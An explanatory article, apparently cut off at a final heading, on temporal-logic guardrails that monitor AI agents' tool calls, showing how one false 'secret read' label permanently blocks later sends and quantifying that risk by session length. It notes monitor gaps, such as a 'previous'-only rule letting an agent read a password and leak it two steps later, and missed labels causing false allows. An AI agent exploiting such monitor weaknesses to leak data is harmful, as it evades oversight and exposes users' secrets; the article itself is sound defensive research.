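# How one false label becomes a permanent block under "once" rules for AI agents

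## What does a rule such as "once a secret has been read, do not send" check?

An AI agent is a large language model that uses tools to read files, query databases, run commands and send messages. It chooses each step based on what the earlier steps returned. Developers add guardrails, which are programs that check each tool call the model proposes and either allow or block it. The simplest guardrails check each call by itself, such as by refusing any payment above a set amount. But many harms can't be detected from a single call. Reading a password file and posting to a public web address are both ordinary work for a coding agent, but doing the first and then the second can leak the passwords.

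Rules against that kind of sequence have to refer to earlier events in the session. Researchers write them in temporal logic, a family of logics with operators such as "at some earlier point" and "always so far", and they call checking a running program against such rules runtime verification. A rule about secrets also needs some component to determine which events were secret reads, and that component makes mistakes. If it wrongly labels an early event as a secret read, a rule that covers the whole session can block every send that follows.

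### Traces, atoms and labels

The ordered list of what happened in one agent session is the *trace*. Each entry is an *event*, typically a tool call together with its result. Here is a trace of four events from an agent that works on a software project:

1. The agent opens the project's README file.
2. The agent opens `.env`, a file where programmers often keep passwords.
3. The agent runs the tests.
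4. The agent posts a summary to an outside web address.

An *atom* is a yes-or-no statement about one event. A rule against leaking secrets needs the atoms `secret_read`, which holds at event 2, and `send_external`, which holds at event 4. The *labeler* decides whether an atom holds for an event. It can be as simple as an exact match on a tool name or as elaborate as a second language model that reads the content. The *monitor* is the program that evaluates the rule on the labels so far and allows or denies the next call. It uses only the labels, so it cannot check whether event 2 really exposed a secret.

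The labeler determines the two atoms at different times. The monitor has to decide whether to allow a send before the call runs, so the labeler must determine `send_external` from the tool's name and arguments. It can wait for the result to determine `secret_read`, and often has to, because nobody can tell from a search query whether the results will contain a password.

### Four operators that look back

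Four past-time operators can express most of what people want to say about a session's history. In the table, A and B stand for any atoms, and each row has its own four-event trace.

| Operator | Holds now if | Labels at events 1 to 4 | Operator at events 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| O A ("once A") | A held at this event or any earlier one | `secret_read`: no, yes, no, no | no, yes, yes, yes |
| H A ("historically A") | A held at this event and every earlier one | `inside_project`: yes, yes, no, yes | yes, yes, no, no |
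| Y A ("previous A") | A held at the event just before | `secret_read`: no, yes, no, no | no, no, yes, no |
| A S B ("A since B") | B held at some event up to now, and A has held at every event after it | `login` (B): no, yes, no, no; `no_logout` (A): yes, yes, yes, no | no, yes, yes, no |

In the first row, the agent reads a secret at event 2, and "once `secret_read`" holds from then on. In the second, the agent touches a file outside the project at event 3, so it no longer counts as having always stayed inside, even after it returns at event 4. Y checks only the previous event, so the secret read at event 2 makes it true at event 3 but not at event 4. Event 1 has no previous event, so Y is false there by the usual convention. The last row checks whether the agent is currently logged in. It logged in at event 2, and the statement holds until the logout at event 4.

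H A means the same as "not O not A", since A has always held exactly when its opposite has never held. O A is the special case of "since" where the left-hand side is always true. A monitor can evaluate O without keeping the whole trace by using a *latch*, a stored bit that, once set, stays set until something resets it.

All of this assumes that a session is one list. Bollig (2026), in *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows*, objects to that assumption when several agents run at once, because the agent that has to decide may not know about an event that appears earlier in some log. The paper uses "previous" and "since" as conditions inside agent workflows. The problem doesn't arise for a single agent that calls its tools one after another.

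### The rule itself

With these parts the rule reads:

> at every event, `send_external` implies not O `secret_read`

The rule requires that whenever the agent sends something outside, no secret has been read at that event or any earlier one. On the four-event trace above, the monitor allows events 1 to 3 and denies event 4.

The rule is an implication that only a send can break, so an agent may read any number of secrets. If the agent posts its summary before opening `.env`, neither call breaks the rule. Because O includes the current event, the rule also catches a single shell command that reads a password file and uploads it.

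The rule checks the order of events, not whether the message contains the secret. After event 2, the monitor will deny an email about lunch just as it denies one with the password in it. Checking order is easier than tracking where the data went, and it errs on the side of caution.

The same rule can also be written looking forward from the read, as "after a secret read, no external send ever occurs". Both versions forbid the same traces, those where a secret read happens before a send or at the same time. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), a system that checks an agent's plan before any tool runs, includes the forward version among its templates as "absence after".

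### Where the labels come from

Some atoms take almost no judgement to label. If the only ways to send data out of the system are tools called `send_email` and `http_post`, the labeler can determine `send_external` from the tool name, perhaps also checking the recipient's domain. If all secrets are stored in one directory, it can determine `secret_read` from the file path. Errors in these labels come from mistakes in the list of tools, domains or paths, which someone can correct.

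Other atoms depend on what a text means. Examples are whether a customer's email contains confidential terms, and whether a long random string in a log is an access key or a build identifier. The labeler for these atoms has to be a classifier or a language model, and it will mislabel some texts however carefully it is set up. Most of the label errors that matter for "once" rules come from these atoms.

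The distinction between the two kinds is less reliable than it looks, though. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded agent sessions through an existing monitor called MonPoly, without running any agent. One of their rules uses the "once" operator to require an approval earlier in the trace before any destructive action, such as a deletion. They labeled tool calls by matching keyword patterns. In one recorded session, the agent searches a database, reads an entry, calls a tool named `confirm_for_deletion` and then deletes. The labeler marks the third call as an approval and the fourth as destructive, so the rule is satisfied.

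The patterns also included "ack", short for "acknowledge", as a sign of approval, which matched unrelated tool names for the chat service Slack. Other patterns mislabeled read-only calls as approvals or financial actions. Kekatos and colleagues found the errors during validation and explicitly excluded the read-only calls. They also state that a structural monitor of this kind cannot decide policies that depend on the meaning of free text. A monitor can still use a label for such a meaning, but something else has to supply the label.

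### Wrong labels and wrong decisions

A labeler can make two kinds of error. It produces a *false label* when it marks an atom as holding but the atom does not hold, and p is the rate of false labels per truly negative event. If the labeler marks 2 out of 200 harmless results as secrets, p is 1%. It produces a *missed label* when it marks an atom as not holding but the atom does hold, and q is the rate of missed labels per truly positive event. The number of events the labeler has judged so far is n, which can be far smaller than the number of steps in the session. If an agent takes 50 steps and only 12 return text for the labeler to examine, n is 12.

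The monitor's decisions can also be wrong in two ways. A *false block* is a denial of a call that the rule, applied to the true events, would allow. A *false allow* is the approval of a call that the rule, applied to the true events, would deny. If the agent really did read a secret earlier, denying the lunch email is not a false block. The user may find the denial silly, but the rule requires it, so a perfect labeler wouldn't prevent it.

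An error in a label is not yet an error in a decision. Suppose the labeler takes the build identifier in a test log for an access key:

- The agent finishes its work without sending anything outside. The label was false and nothing came of it.
- The agent had already sent its only message before the log appeared. Again no harm, since the rule only looks back.
- The agent had opened `.env` ten steps earlier, and the labeler had caught that. The monitor denies the next send, and it is right to.
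- The agent had opened `.env` and the labeler had missed it. The monitor still denies the next send, which is the correct decision reached for a wrong reason.
- The agent has read no secret at all and now tries to send. This is the false block.

Similarly, a missed label may not change the rule's decision. If the agent reads two real secrets and the labeler catches only the second, the rule still correctly denies any send after the second read. A false allow occurs only if the labeler missed every secret read before the send or failed to recognise the send itself.

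So a labeler's error rate doesn't translate directly into an error rate for the monitor, and whether a false label makes the monitor too strict or too lax depends on the rule. In the running example, a false `secret_read` makes it too strict. In the approval rule of Kekatos and colleagues, a false "approved" makes it too lax, because the label meets the rule's requirement for an earlier approval. After they corrected the keyword patterns, the share of successful attacks on which some rule fired rose from 61.6% to 70.1%, and the share of harmless sessions on which one fired fell from 31.7% to 29.3%. That is roughly what one would expect if false approvals had been hiding attacks and false "financial" labels had been causing false alarms.

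### Rule languages for agents

Several research groups have built systems that enforce rules of this form. The systems differ mostly in what they count as an event and in how much judgement it takes to decide whether an atom is true.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which has a predicate called `Before`. A typical use requires the agent to have called `open` on a file at least once before it calls `read` on that file. O also tests whether something has happened at least once, but here the earlier event must have happened for the later action to be allowed, while under the secrets rule it must not have happened. For each event, Agent-C records the tool, its arguments, its output, and facts about the state of the underlying system just before the call. A rule for a shop's customer-service agent can therefore require that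 before the agent fetches the details of an order, it must have successfully looked up the user by email, and the order must belong to that user.

When the model proposes a call, Agent-C appends it to the trace, translates the trace and the rule into one logical formula, and passes that to a solver, a program that determines whether a formula can be true. If it can't be, the model has to generate a different call. Kamath and colleagues report that agents under Agent-C complied with the policy in 100% of cases on retail and airline benchmarks, compared with 77.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 83.7% for GPT-5 without Agent-C. The atoms in the rules they describe come from tool names, arguments, outputs and database lookups, so perfect compliance with the labels is close to perfect compliance with the facts. That would no longer follow if a content classifier supplied the labels.

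*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) takes a similar approach to enforcement. Its trace lists each tool call's name, arguments, result and position. The built-in atoms check whether a call occurred, the order of calls, and a call's arguments and return value. Users can also add their own yes-or-no functions, and one of these could be a fallible content labeler. Before a call runs, AgentLTL adds it to the trace so far, called the prefix, and checks the extended prefix. The call runs only if it doesn't definitively violate any rule that a prefix can settle.

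Once a secret read and a later send are in the trace, the secrets rule has been violated, and nothing that happens afterwards can undo that. AgentLTL waits until the session is over to check a rule such as "every search must eventually lead to a citation", because the citation may still come. The effect of a denial is a separate choice. In one setting that Elkoussy and Perez tested, the agent gets a warning, and the same call goes through if the agent repeats it unchanged. In another, three violations of the same rule end the run.

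*Temporal guardrails for LLM conversations* (2026), by Itay Cohen, Klaus Havelund, Moran Omer and Doron Peled, presents TemporalGuard, which applies past-time rules to conversations instead of tool calls. Nikolaou and colleagues describe it as enforcing constraints on a conversation up to the present moment. They also mention that Amazon has added temporal policies through a language called Dogwood. The events in TemporalGuard are messages, which have no tool name or file path to show what they are about. Whether a user has disclosed a medical condition, or the assistant has already given a warning, has to be judged from the text, and each judgment is a label that can be wrong.

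## Why does one false label block every later send?

The latch that a monitor keeps for "once" is a single bit, and nothing in its update rule ever clears that bit. Havelund and Roşu, in *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties*, a 2002 paper from NASA's Ames Research Center, showed how to generate such monitors for ordinary programs. A monitor can work out a past-time formula from the current event and the formula's value one event earlier. "Once A" holds now if A holds now, or if "once A" already held one event ago. For the secrets rule, that gives:

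> new bit = current `secret_read` label OR old bit

The bit starts at 0, a label of "yes" counts as 1, and there are four possible cases:

| Old bit | Current label | New bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the old bit is 1, the new bit is 1 whatever the label is, so the bit can go from 0 to 1 but never back. After n events it equals label 1 OR label 2 OR ... OR label n, so one false 1 sets it permanently, even if a thousand correct labels of 0 follow. Plain past-time logic can't compare the number of 0s with the number of 1s, because it has no arithmetic. The survey *SoK* (2026) makes this point about rates over a rolling window, which need either a special encoding or a richer logic that can count.

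Havelund and Roşu's monitors store only the current and previous value of each part of the formula. The secrets rule has five parts (the whole rule, `send_external`, `secret_read`, "once `secret_read`" and its negation), so it needs ten bits however long the session runs. The monitor therefore soon has no record of which event set the bit for "once `secret_read`". If a developer later finds that the event was harmless, there is no stored label to correct.

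The block comes from the meaning of "once", and the single bit is only an efficient way to compute "once". Keeping the whole trace instead of the bit therefore doesn't remove the block by itself. Agent-C, the solver-based system of Kamath and colleagues, checks the full trace at every call, and a false label would still be in that trace each time.

Proving that the monitor is correct does not prevent the block either. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor written in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. Its policies can use "previous", "once" and "since", and they proved that the monitor's evaluation agrees with the logic's definition for every possible history. But when a false label triggers a "once" rule, that definition itself requires the monitor to deny later sends. Their guarantee about real actions also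 assumes that the monitor's observations match the true state of the environment, which no proof about the evaluator can establish.

This mattered less in the programs that Havelund and Roşu had in mind, where an atom might record that a program had acquired a lock. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, point out that traditional monitoring assumes fully observable atoms with well-defined meanings, whereas somebody or something has to interpret a language model's output. They use language models to label events and a formal monitor to check the order of those events. That division makes sense, since they also found that language models get worse at judging order as events lie further apart. But the monitor then treats uncertain labels as exact.

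### Two states and no way back

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, drew almost the same mechanism in 2000 as a machine with two states. His example forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. Adapted to secrets, the machine works like this:

- It starts in the state "no secret read". Any event without a `secret_read` label leaves it there, including a send. An event with that label moves it to the state "secret read".
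- In the state "secret read", any event other than an external send leaves it where it is. There is no transition for an external send, so the monitor denies the call.

No arrow leads from "secret read" back to "no secret read". A state that a machine can enter but not leave is called *absorbing*. A false label puts the machine in the same absorbing state as a true one, and it behaves the same way from then on.

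Schneider's monitors stop the whole program when it is about to break the policy, so one false label could cause at most one stop. A monitor for an agent usually denies the call and lets the agent continue, so one false label can cause many denials in a row.

Schneider also proved that a monitor that enforces a stricter policy also enforces the original one, because ruling out more behavior never breaks a policy of this kind. If the labeler makes false labels but misses nothing, the monitor in effect enforces a stricter secrets rule and no forbidden send gets through, so the error can look harmless from a security point of view. But he adds that the extra strictness can have significant adverse consequences, and gives the extreme case of a policy that permits no execution at all.

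The absorbing state doesn't depend on temporal operators either. *Sapien* (2026) describes a policy language based on regular expressions, which are patterns for sequences. The language permits a call only if the history plus that call could begin a permitted sequence. The secrets rule would be written as "any number of events that are not secret reads, then any number of events that are not external sends". After a `secret_read` label, the rest of the session has to match the second half of the pattern, which allows no external sends. Sapien can delegate some conditions to a language model classifier, so a false label could enter there too.

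### A README with a sample key

Suppose a coding agent is fixing a bug in a public project. The README contains a made-up API key (a password that one program uses to access another) to show users where to put their own. The labeler mistakes the sample for a real key and marks event 2 as a secret read. It labels the other nine events correctly.

In the table, "truth" and "label" refer to the atom `secret_read`. The true bit is the value of "once `secret_read`" computed from the truth, and the computed bit is its value computed from the labels.

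| Event | Truth | Label | True bit | Computed bit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lists the project's files | no | no | 0 | 0 | allow |
| 2. Reads the README | no | **yes** | 0 | 1 | allow |
| 3. Runs the tests | no | no | 0 | 1 | allow |
| 4. Posts the test results to an outside chat | no | no | 0 | 1 | **deny** |
| 5. Edits a source file | no | no | 0 | 1 | allow |
| 6. Runs the tests again | no | no | 0 | 1 | allow |
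| 7. Submits the fix to an outside code host | no | no | 0 | 1 | **deny** |
| 8. Reads the changelog | no | no | 0 | 1 | allow |
| 9. Adds a line to the changelog | no | no | 0 | 1 | allow |
| 10. Emails a summary to the maintainer | no | no | 0 | 1 | **deny** |

The labeler mislabels only one of the ten events, but that error causes the monitor to wrongly block all three sends. The error occurs at event 2 and has no visible effect until event 4, when the monitor blocks a send that has nothing to do with the README.

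What happens to the agent then depends on what a denial does. Under AgentLTL's limit of three violations, event 10 would end the run. Under its warning setting, the agent could send each message by repeating the call, but it would get the same warning at the next send.

The agent can do little to fix this within the session. When a rule requires an earlier approval, a denied agent can get that approval, and Sankar and colleagues' system returns a hint to do so. When a rule forbids sending after a secret read, no later event can remove the one that set the bit. Sankar and colleagues also built a search that tries to edit a denied call so that the policy admits it. If an account has already spent 60 units of a budget of 100, the search can cut a proposed payment of 70 to 40, provided the task allows a smaller amount. The search found an admissible edit for 88 of 252 recorded denials that were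 due to argument values.

But the search changes only the arguments, not the history. At event 4, it could shorten the message or remove the word "key", and the monitor would still deny the call because the computed bit is 1 for every message. The call would get through only if an edit stopped it from being an external send, for example by changing the recipient to an internal one, but that doesn't help if the maintainer is outside the company.

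### The same trace when only the previous event counts

Now take a rule that checks one event back: at every event, `send_external` implies not Y `secret_read`. The labels are the same as before.

| Event | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label `secret_read` | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Once `secret_read`" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
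| "Previous `secret_read`" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Previous" is wrong at event 3 and right again from event 4. The agent runs its tests at event 3 rather than sending, so the monitor allows all three sends. If the agent had tried to send at event 3, the monitor would have denied only that send.

This monitor also stores one bit between events, but it replaces the bit with the newest label each time, so the correct label from event 3 overwrites the false one from event 2. How long a false label has an effect can depend on the convention for the start of the trace. Havelund and Roşu treat the first event as if the same state had also held before it, so "previous A" is true at event 1 whenever A is. Under their convention, a false label at event 1 would affect events 1 and 2.

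The "previous" rule is a poor defence against leaks because the monitor discards true labels as fast as false ones. An agent could read a real password at event 2, run the tests and send the password at event 4 without breaking the rule.

### "After a secret read, never send"

The forward version of the secrets rule has a standard form. *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, an online catalogue of common rules in temporal logic, gives a formula for "P is false after Q", meaning that whenever Q holds, P is false from then on. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) uses this form for the rule that no call may modify a file after the anti-money-laundering check.

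With A for `secret_read` and B for `send_external`, the two versions are:

> looking back: at every event, B implies not O A
>
> looking forward: at every event, A implies that B is false at this event and at every later one

A trace breaks the backward version if B holds at some event and A holds at that event or an earlier one. It breaks the forward version if A holds at some event and B holds at that event or a later one. Both conditions require A at some event i and B at some event j, with i ≤ j, so the two versions are equivalent and a false label does the same damage in both.

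The forward version also preserves the false label's effect, but in a rewritten rule. The monitor of Alamdari and colleagues uses a method called progression, which rewrites the rule after each event into what the rest of the trace must still satisfy. After the README is labeled as a secret, the remaining rule is "never send". An event without a send leaves that rule unchanged, so it still applies at events 4, 7 and 10.

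The equivalence needs care when A and B hold at the same event. In everyday English, "after a secret read" usually means from the next event on. That reading requires i < j, so it permits reading and uploading a password file in one command. Either version can express it, by starting the ban one event later or by checking "once" as of the previous event. The two versions are equivalent only if both use the same reading.

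Schneider's machine uses the weaker reading. A step that both reads a file and sends would take the "file read" transition, and the machine rejects only later sends. This matters only when one step can do both, as it can for an agent with a shell, so that agent's monitor has to update the bit before it decides about the send.

Including the current event can also cause a permanent block, even when every label is right. AWS's guide to its Dogwood language, *Authoring temporal policies*, has an example that forbids a money transfer if another transfer completed within the last minute. The condition matches completed transfers. If it matched requested ones, each new request would match itself and the policy would forbid transfers permanently. To a user, that would look much like a block caused by a false label.

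### How long "permanent" lasts

The block lasts only as long as the monitor keeps the history that contains the false label, and that time varies by system.

The secrets rule is close to one that companies want. InfoQ (2026), a news site for software developers, reports that teams ask for a ban on contacting outside parties after touching confidential data. Amazon's older policy language, Cedar, considers one request at a time, so it can't express this rule or carry a false label forward.

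Dogwood limits how long a false label can block sends. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, each session has its own history, which starts empty. If a developer adds or updates a temporal policy, the service ends any open sessions. Each condition also has a time window of at most 24 hours. The README error could therefore block sends until the session ends or 24 hours pass, whichever comes first. If an agent works for only an afternoon, the block could last for the whole job.

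Starting a new session clears the false label, but it also clears any label set when the agent read a real secret. Shorter windows and deliberate resets have the same tradeoff.

The history can also be narrower than a session. Sankar and colleagues let a policy apply "once" only to events that share a user, a conversation or a resource. A false label then blocks later sends only within that group.

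### A missed secret read lasts just as long

In a version of the ten-event trace with one change, the agent reads a settings file at event 2 that contains a real database password, and the labeler doesn't recognise the password. The true bit is 1 from event 2 on, but the computed bit stays at 0 to the end, so the monitor allows the sends at events 4, 7 and 10. All three are false allows, and the correct labels from event 3 on don't prevent them.

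The two cases mirror each other because the true bit and the computed bit follow the same update rule, under which each can change from 0 to 1 but never back. If only one of them changes, they disagree until the other changes too.

So a run of false blocks ends if the agent reads a real secret, because denying later sends is then correct. The user won't notice the change, since the monitor denies every send both before and after. A run of false allows ends at the next event that the labeler marks as a secret read, whether or not it is one. If the agent in the changed trace read the README with the sample key at event 5, the false label there would make the monitor correctly deny the sends at events 7 and 10, but the message from event 4 would already have been sent.

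Under a "once" rule, a single false label and a single missed secret read are therefore equally persistent. They differ only over many events. One false label among any number of harmless events sets the bit, and if each harmless event has an independent chance p of being falsely labeled, the chance of at least one false label in n events is 1-(1-p)^n. The bit stays wrongly at 0 only if the labeler misses every real secret read and also makes no false label.

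## How fast does the risk of a false block grow with session length?

Take a session in which the agent reads no real secret, so that every `secret_read` label is a false one. The labeler judges n events and gets each of them wrong with probability p. Assume for now that the errors are independent, which real errors often aren't. The formula then follows in three steps:

1. The labeler gets any one event right with probability 1-p. If p is 1%, that is 99%.
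2. Independent probabilities multiply, so the labeler gets all n events right with probability (1-p)^n. For 100 events that is 0.99^100, or 36.6%.
3. The bit for "once `secret_read`" stays at 0 only if all n labels are right. It is therefore wrongly at 1 with the remaining probability, 1-(1-p)^n, which is 63.4% for 100 events.

Statisticians use the same formula for the family-wise error rate, the chance of at least one false positive among many independent tests.

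| Events judged (n) | Risk at p = 1% | np at p = 1% | Risk at p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 10% | 1.0% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 50% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 100% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 300% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 1,000% | 63.2% |

The np column shows the average number of false labels per session, a common shortcut for estimating the risk. It is close to the exact risk when np is small. With two events, the exact risk is 2p - p². The shortcut drops the p², so it counts a session with two false labels twice, although one false label is enough to set the bit. When np is below 0.1, the shortcut overstates the risk by at most about a twentieth of its true value. At n = 50 it gives 50% instead of 39.5%, and beyond n = 100 it exceeds 100%.

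The risk of a false block reaches one half when (1-p)^n = 1/2, which happens at about n = 0.69/p. That is 69 events at p = 1% and 693 at p = 0.1%, so a labeler with a tenth of the error rate lets a session run about ten times as long at the same risk.

The risk rises fastest at the start. Every event has the same chance p of a false label, but a false label changes the bit only if it is still 0. At p = 1%, event 1 adds 1 percentage point to the risk, and event 101 adds 0.37 percentage points.

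### Blocked sessions and denied sends

At p = 1% and n = 100, 63.4% of sessions end with the bit wrongly at 1. The share of sends that the monitor denies can be lower, because a false label at event 90, for example, comes after most of the session's messages have gone out.

The share of sends that the monitor denies depends on when the agent sends. Suppose the sends are spread evenly, with one after each of the n judged events. The monitor denies the send after event k if at least one of the first k labels was false, which has probability 1-(1-p)^k. Averaging over all n sends gives:

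> share of sends denied = 1 - [(1-p) + (1-p)^2 + ... + (1-p)^n] / n

The sum in square brackets is the average number of sends that get through. It is a geometric series and equals (1-p) × (1-(1-p)^n) / p. With p = 1% and n = 100, that is 0.99 × 0.634 / 0.01, or 62.8. The monitor denies the other 37.2 of the 100 sends on average, so the share denied is 37.2%.

By contrast, if a rule makes each send depend on the label of a single event, it denies 1% of sends, however long the session is.

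| Events judged (n), p = 1% | Sessions that end with the bit wrongly at 1 | Sends denied under "once" | Sends denied if only one event counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 5.3% | 1% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 21.8% | 1% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 37.2% | 1% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 68.6% | 1% |

Both rules get the same labels, with an average of one false label per 100 events, and differ only in how long a false label lasts. Counting only the sessions with at least one false block would hide this difference, because if the agent sends after every event, the "once" rule and the one-event rule both produce at least one false block in 63.4% of 100-event sessions.

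Coding agents probably don't spread their sends evenly. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a dataset of coding sessions from real users, the agent's last tool calls before it replies to the user are most often commands for the version-control tool git or for GitHub, which commit changes or push them to a remote repository. A commit stays on the user's machine, but a push to an outside host is an external send. The later a push comes, the more labels there are before it that could be false.

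Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions with the coding agent Claude Code, gives a rough idea of how much this matters. A typical session has about four turns, each consisting of a user's prompt and the work that follows, and a prompt leads to around 10 actions on average. If a session has four turns of 10 actions, a labeler judges all 40 with p = 1%, and the agent pushes its work at the end of each turn, the monitor denies the four pushes with probabilities of 9.6%, 18.2%, 26.0% and 33.1%. The average is 21.7%, compared with 18.1% if sends were evenly spread. If the agent pushes only once, at the end, the probability is 33.1%, the same as the share of sessions with a wrong bit.

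In at least one product, the timing of sends doesn't matter. Runlayer sells software that scans agents' tool calls, and its documentation describes a setting that denies every later tool call in a session after a scanner blocks one. The agent keeps running, but without tools. If the scanners wrongly block 1% of harmless calls and the agent attempts 100 calls, it loses 37.2 of them on average. These can be calls of any kind, including reads and edits that couldn't leak anything.

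### How many events a session has

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that no fixed number of steps makes a task long. In its running example, an agent took 98 actions in 22 minutes, but only two changed anything outside. The agent renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person. If a labeler with p = 1% judged all 98 actions and none exposed a secret, there would be a 62.7% chance that the bit was wrongly set to 1 by the end, even though the session contains just one message for the monitor to deny.

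The same paper notes that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. At p = 1%, those retries alone would raise the risk from 18.2% to 55.2%. Estimating n from the number of steps a task should take can therefore greatly understate the risk.

*Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) has the largest count of actual tool calls. It covers 13.5 million sessions with GitHub Copilot's coding agent from the first week of June 2026. The median session had 13 tool calls, the mean was 43.6, and one session in ten had more than 111. *AgentLogs* (2026), a dataset of agents that run in the cloud on GitHub, has a similar mean of 45.6. But Copilot's agent accounts for 98.8% of its runs, so the agreement is weak evidence about other agents.

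Sessions were longer in *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), which logged about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers' daily use of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The median was 25 tool calls, one session in ten had more than 176, and one in a hundred had more than 1,438. The developers were computer systems researchers, so they may well give agents bigger jobs than most users do. *WeaveBench* (2026) tests agents that also operate graphical programs on deliberately long computer tasks. The best attempt at each task took a median of 76 tool calls and at most 471.

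The next table shows the risk for sessions of these lengths, assuming that no real secret appears and the labeler checks every call.

| Session | Tool calls | Risk at p = 1% | Risk at p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot, median | 13 | 12.2% | 1.3% |
| GitHub Copilot, 90th percentile | 111 | 67.2% | 10.5% |
| Claude Code and Codex, median | 25 | 22.2% | 2.5% |
| Claude Code and Codex, 90th percentile | 176 | 82.9% | 16.1% |
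| Claude Code and Codex, 99th percentile | 1,438 | over 99.9% | 76.3% |
| WeaveBench, median | 76 | 53.4% | 7.3% |

For Copilot's mean session length of 43.6 calls, the formula gives a risk of 35.5% at p = 1%. The average risk over all sessions is lower, because the risk flattens out as n grows and a few very long sessions pull the mean length up.

Those long sessions also contain much of the work. In Liu and colleagues' data, the agent ran short of context, the text a model can take in at once, and had to summarize its earlier messages in 7.8% of sessions. Those sessions accounted for 38.9% of all tool calls, or about 217 calls each. At p = 1%, a session of 217 judged calls has an 88.7% risk of a false block. A developer who tests a "once" rule on short sessions could easily conclude that false blocks are rare, and then find them in most long sessions.

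### What lowers n and what raises p

A session with 111 tool calls can have an n below 111, because the labeler can skip calls that only replace a line in a file or update a plan.

How much this saves depends on the mix of tools. In the Copilot sessions that Liu and colleagues studied, a single tool for opening files accounted for 35.0% of calls and terminal commands for another 17.0%. Suppose a session of 111 calls has the same mix and p is 1%:

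- If the labeler judges every call, the risk is 67.2%.
- If it judges opened files and terminal commands, n is 58 and the risk is 44.2%.
- If it judges only opened files, n is 39 and the risk is 32.4%.

The last option is a bad idea for a rule about secrets, even though it looks best in this list. A terminal command can print a password, and the labeler would miss every secret that reached the agent that way. Code searches also return text, and they made up another 8.1% of calls. The saving can also be smaller for other agents. In *AgentLogs*, shell commands make up 37.4% of tool calls, more than twice the share of terminal commands in the Copilot sessions, and a careful labeler would have to judge the output of most of those calls.

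Skipping calls also reduces the risk only to the extent that the labeler would have mislabeled them. If it almost never mistakes an edit confirmation for a secret, skipping edits lowers n but raises the average p of the remaining events, so the risk hardly changes. The figures in the list assume that p is 1% for every kind of call.

A broad definition of "secret" raises p. A company may want the rule to cover passwords, access keys, customer records, health data and unpublished contracts. It would define `secret_read` as "password or access key or customer record" and so on, so a false "yes" in any category would make the whole atom falsely true. If each of the five categories has a false-label rate of 0.2% and their errors are independent, the combined atom has a rate of 1-0.998^5, or about 1%. Over 100 events, the risk is 18.1% with one category and 63.2% with all five.

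Adding four more categories thus has the same effect as making the session five times as long. This is easy to overlook because a test of each category by itself would show the labeler to be correct on 99.8% of harmless events.

### From an acceptable risk to an error budget

A developer can also start from the risk that users will put up with and work out how good the labeler has to be. If r is the largest acceptable share of harmless sessions that end with the bit wrongly at 1, solving the formula for p gives:

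> p ≤ 1 - (1-r)^(1/n)

To keep the share under 5% in sessions of 200 judged events, p must be at most about 0.026%, or one false label in roughly 3,900 harmless events. The shortcut r/n gives 0.025%, which is safe to use because it is slightly stricter. The limit is about one in 250 at n = 13, Copilot's median, and about one in 28,000 at n = 1,438. It applies to all categories of secret combined, so with five categories and n = 200, each would be allowed about 0.005%.

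A labeler that classifies 99.9% of harmless events correctly would still wrongly set the bit in 18.1% of 200-event sessions.

A developer also needs a lot of data to show that a labeler meets such a limit. Suppose a labeler passes a test if it makes no false labels on 1,000 harmless events. A labeler exactly at the limit of 0.026% would pass 77% of the time, and somewhat worse ones would often pass too. The test would need about 11,700 harmless events to reduce the chance that a labeler at the limit passes to 5%.

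Another approach is to measure false alarms over whole sessions. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) studies verifiers, models that score an agent's work after every step to predict whether the final answer will be right. It defines the false alarm rate as the chance of at least one alarm during a run that ends in a correct answer. For a "once" rule, the counterpart is the share of harmless sessions with at least one false label.

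To control that rate, they collect runs that ended well, record the most alarming score in each, and choose a threshold that few of those scores cross. Their formula for the smallest usable sample gives 59 runs for a false alarm rate of 5% at 95% confidence. At 200 events per run, that is 11,800 events, so the method saves no data. But it doesn't need the errors within a run to be independent, because it doesn't multiply error rates across events.

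In their experiments, a threshold that didn't account for repeated checks sometimes produced more false alarms than intended. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, an unmodified verifier set to a false alarm rate of 40% had an actual rate of 60%. The same approach stayed within its limit on a set of medical questions.

Setting the threshold from the most alarming scores lowered the rate on HotpotQA to 12%, but the verifier then caught only 36% of the failing runs, down from 84%. A stricter threshold for `secret_read` would likewise produce fewer false labels but miss more real secrets. The size of this trade-off depends on how well the scores separate real secrets from harmless text.

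Part of that loss came from using only one score per run. Sadhuka and colleagues' full method compares the whole sequence of scores with the sequences typical of good and bad runs, and it caught 78% of the failing runs at a false alarm rate of 31%. A "once" rule can't use the sequence this way. If the labeler outputs "yes" whenever a score crosses a fixed threshold, the bit depends only on the highest score so far.

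## What changes when the labeler's errors are not independent?

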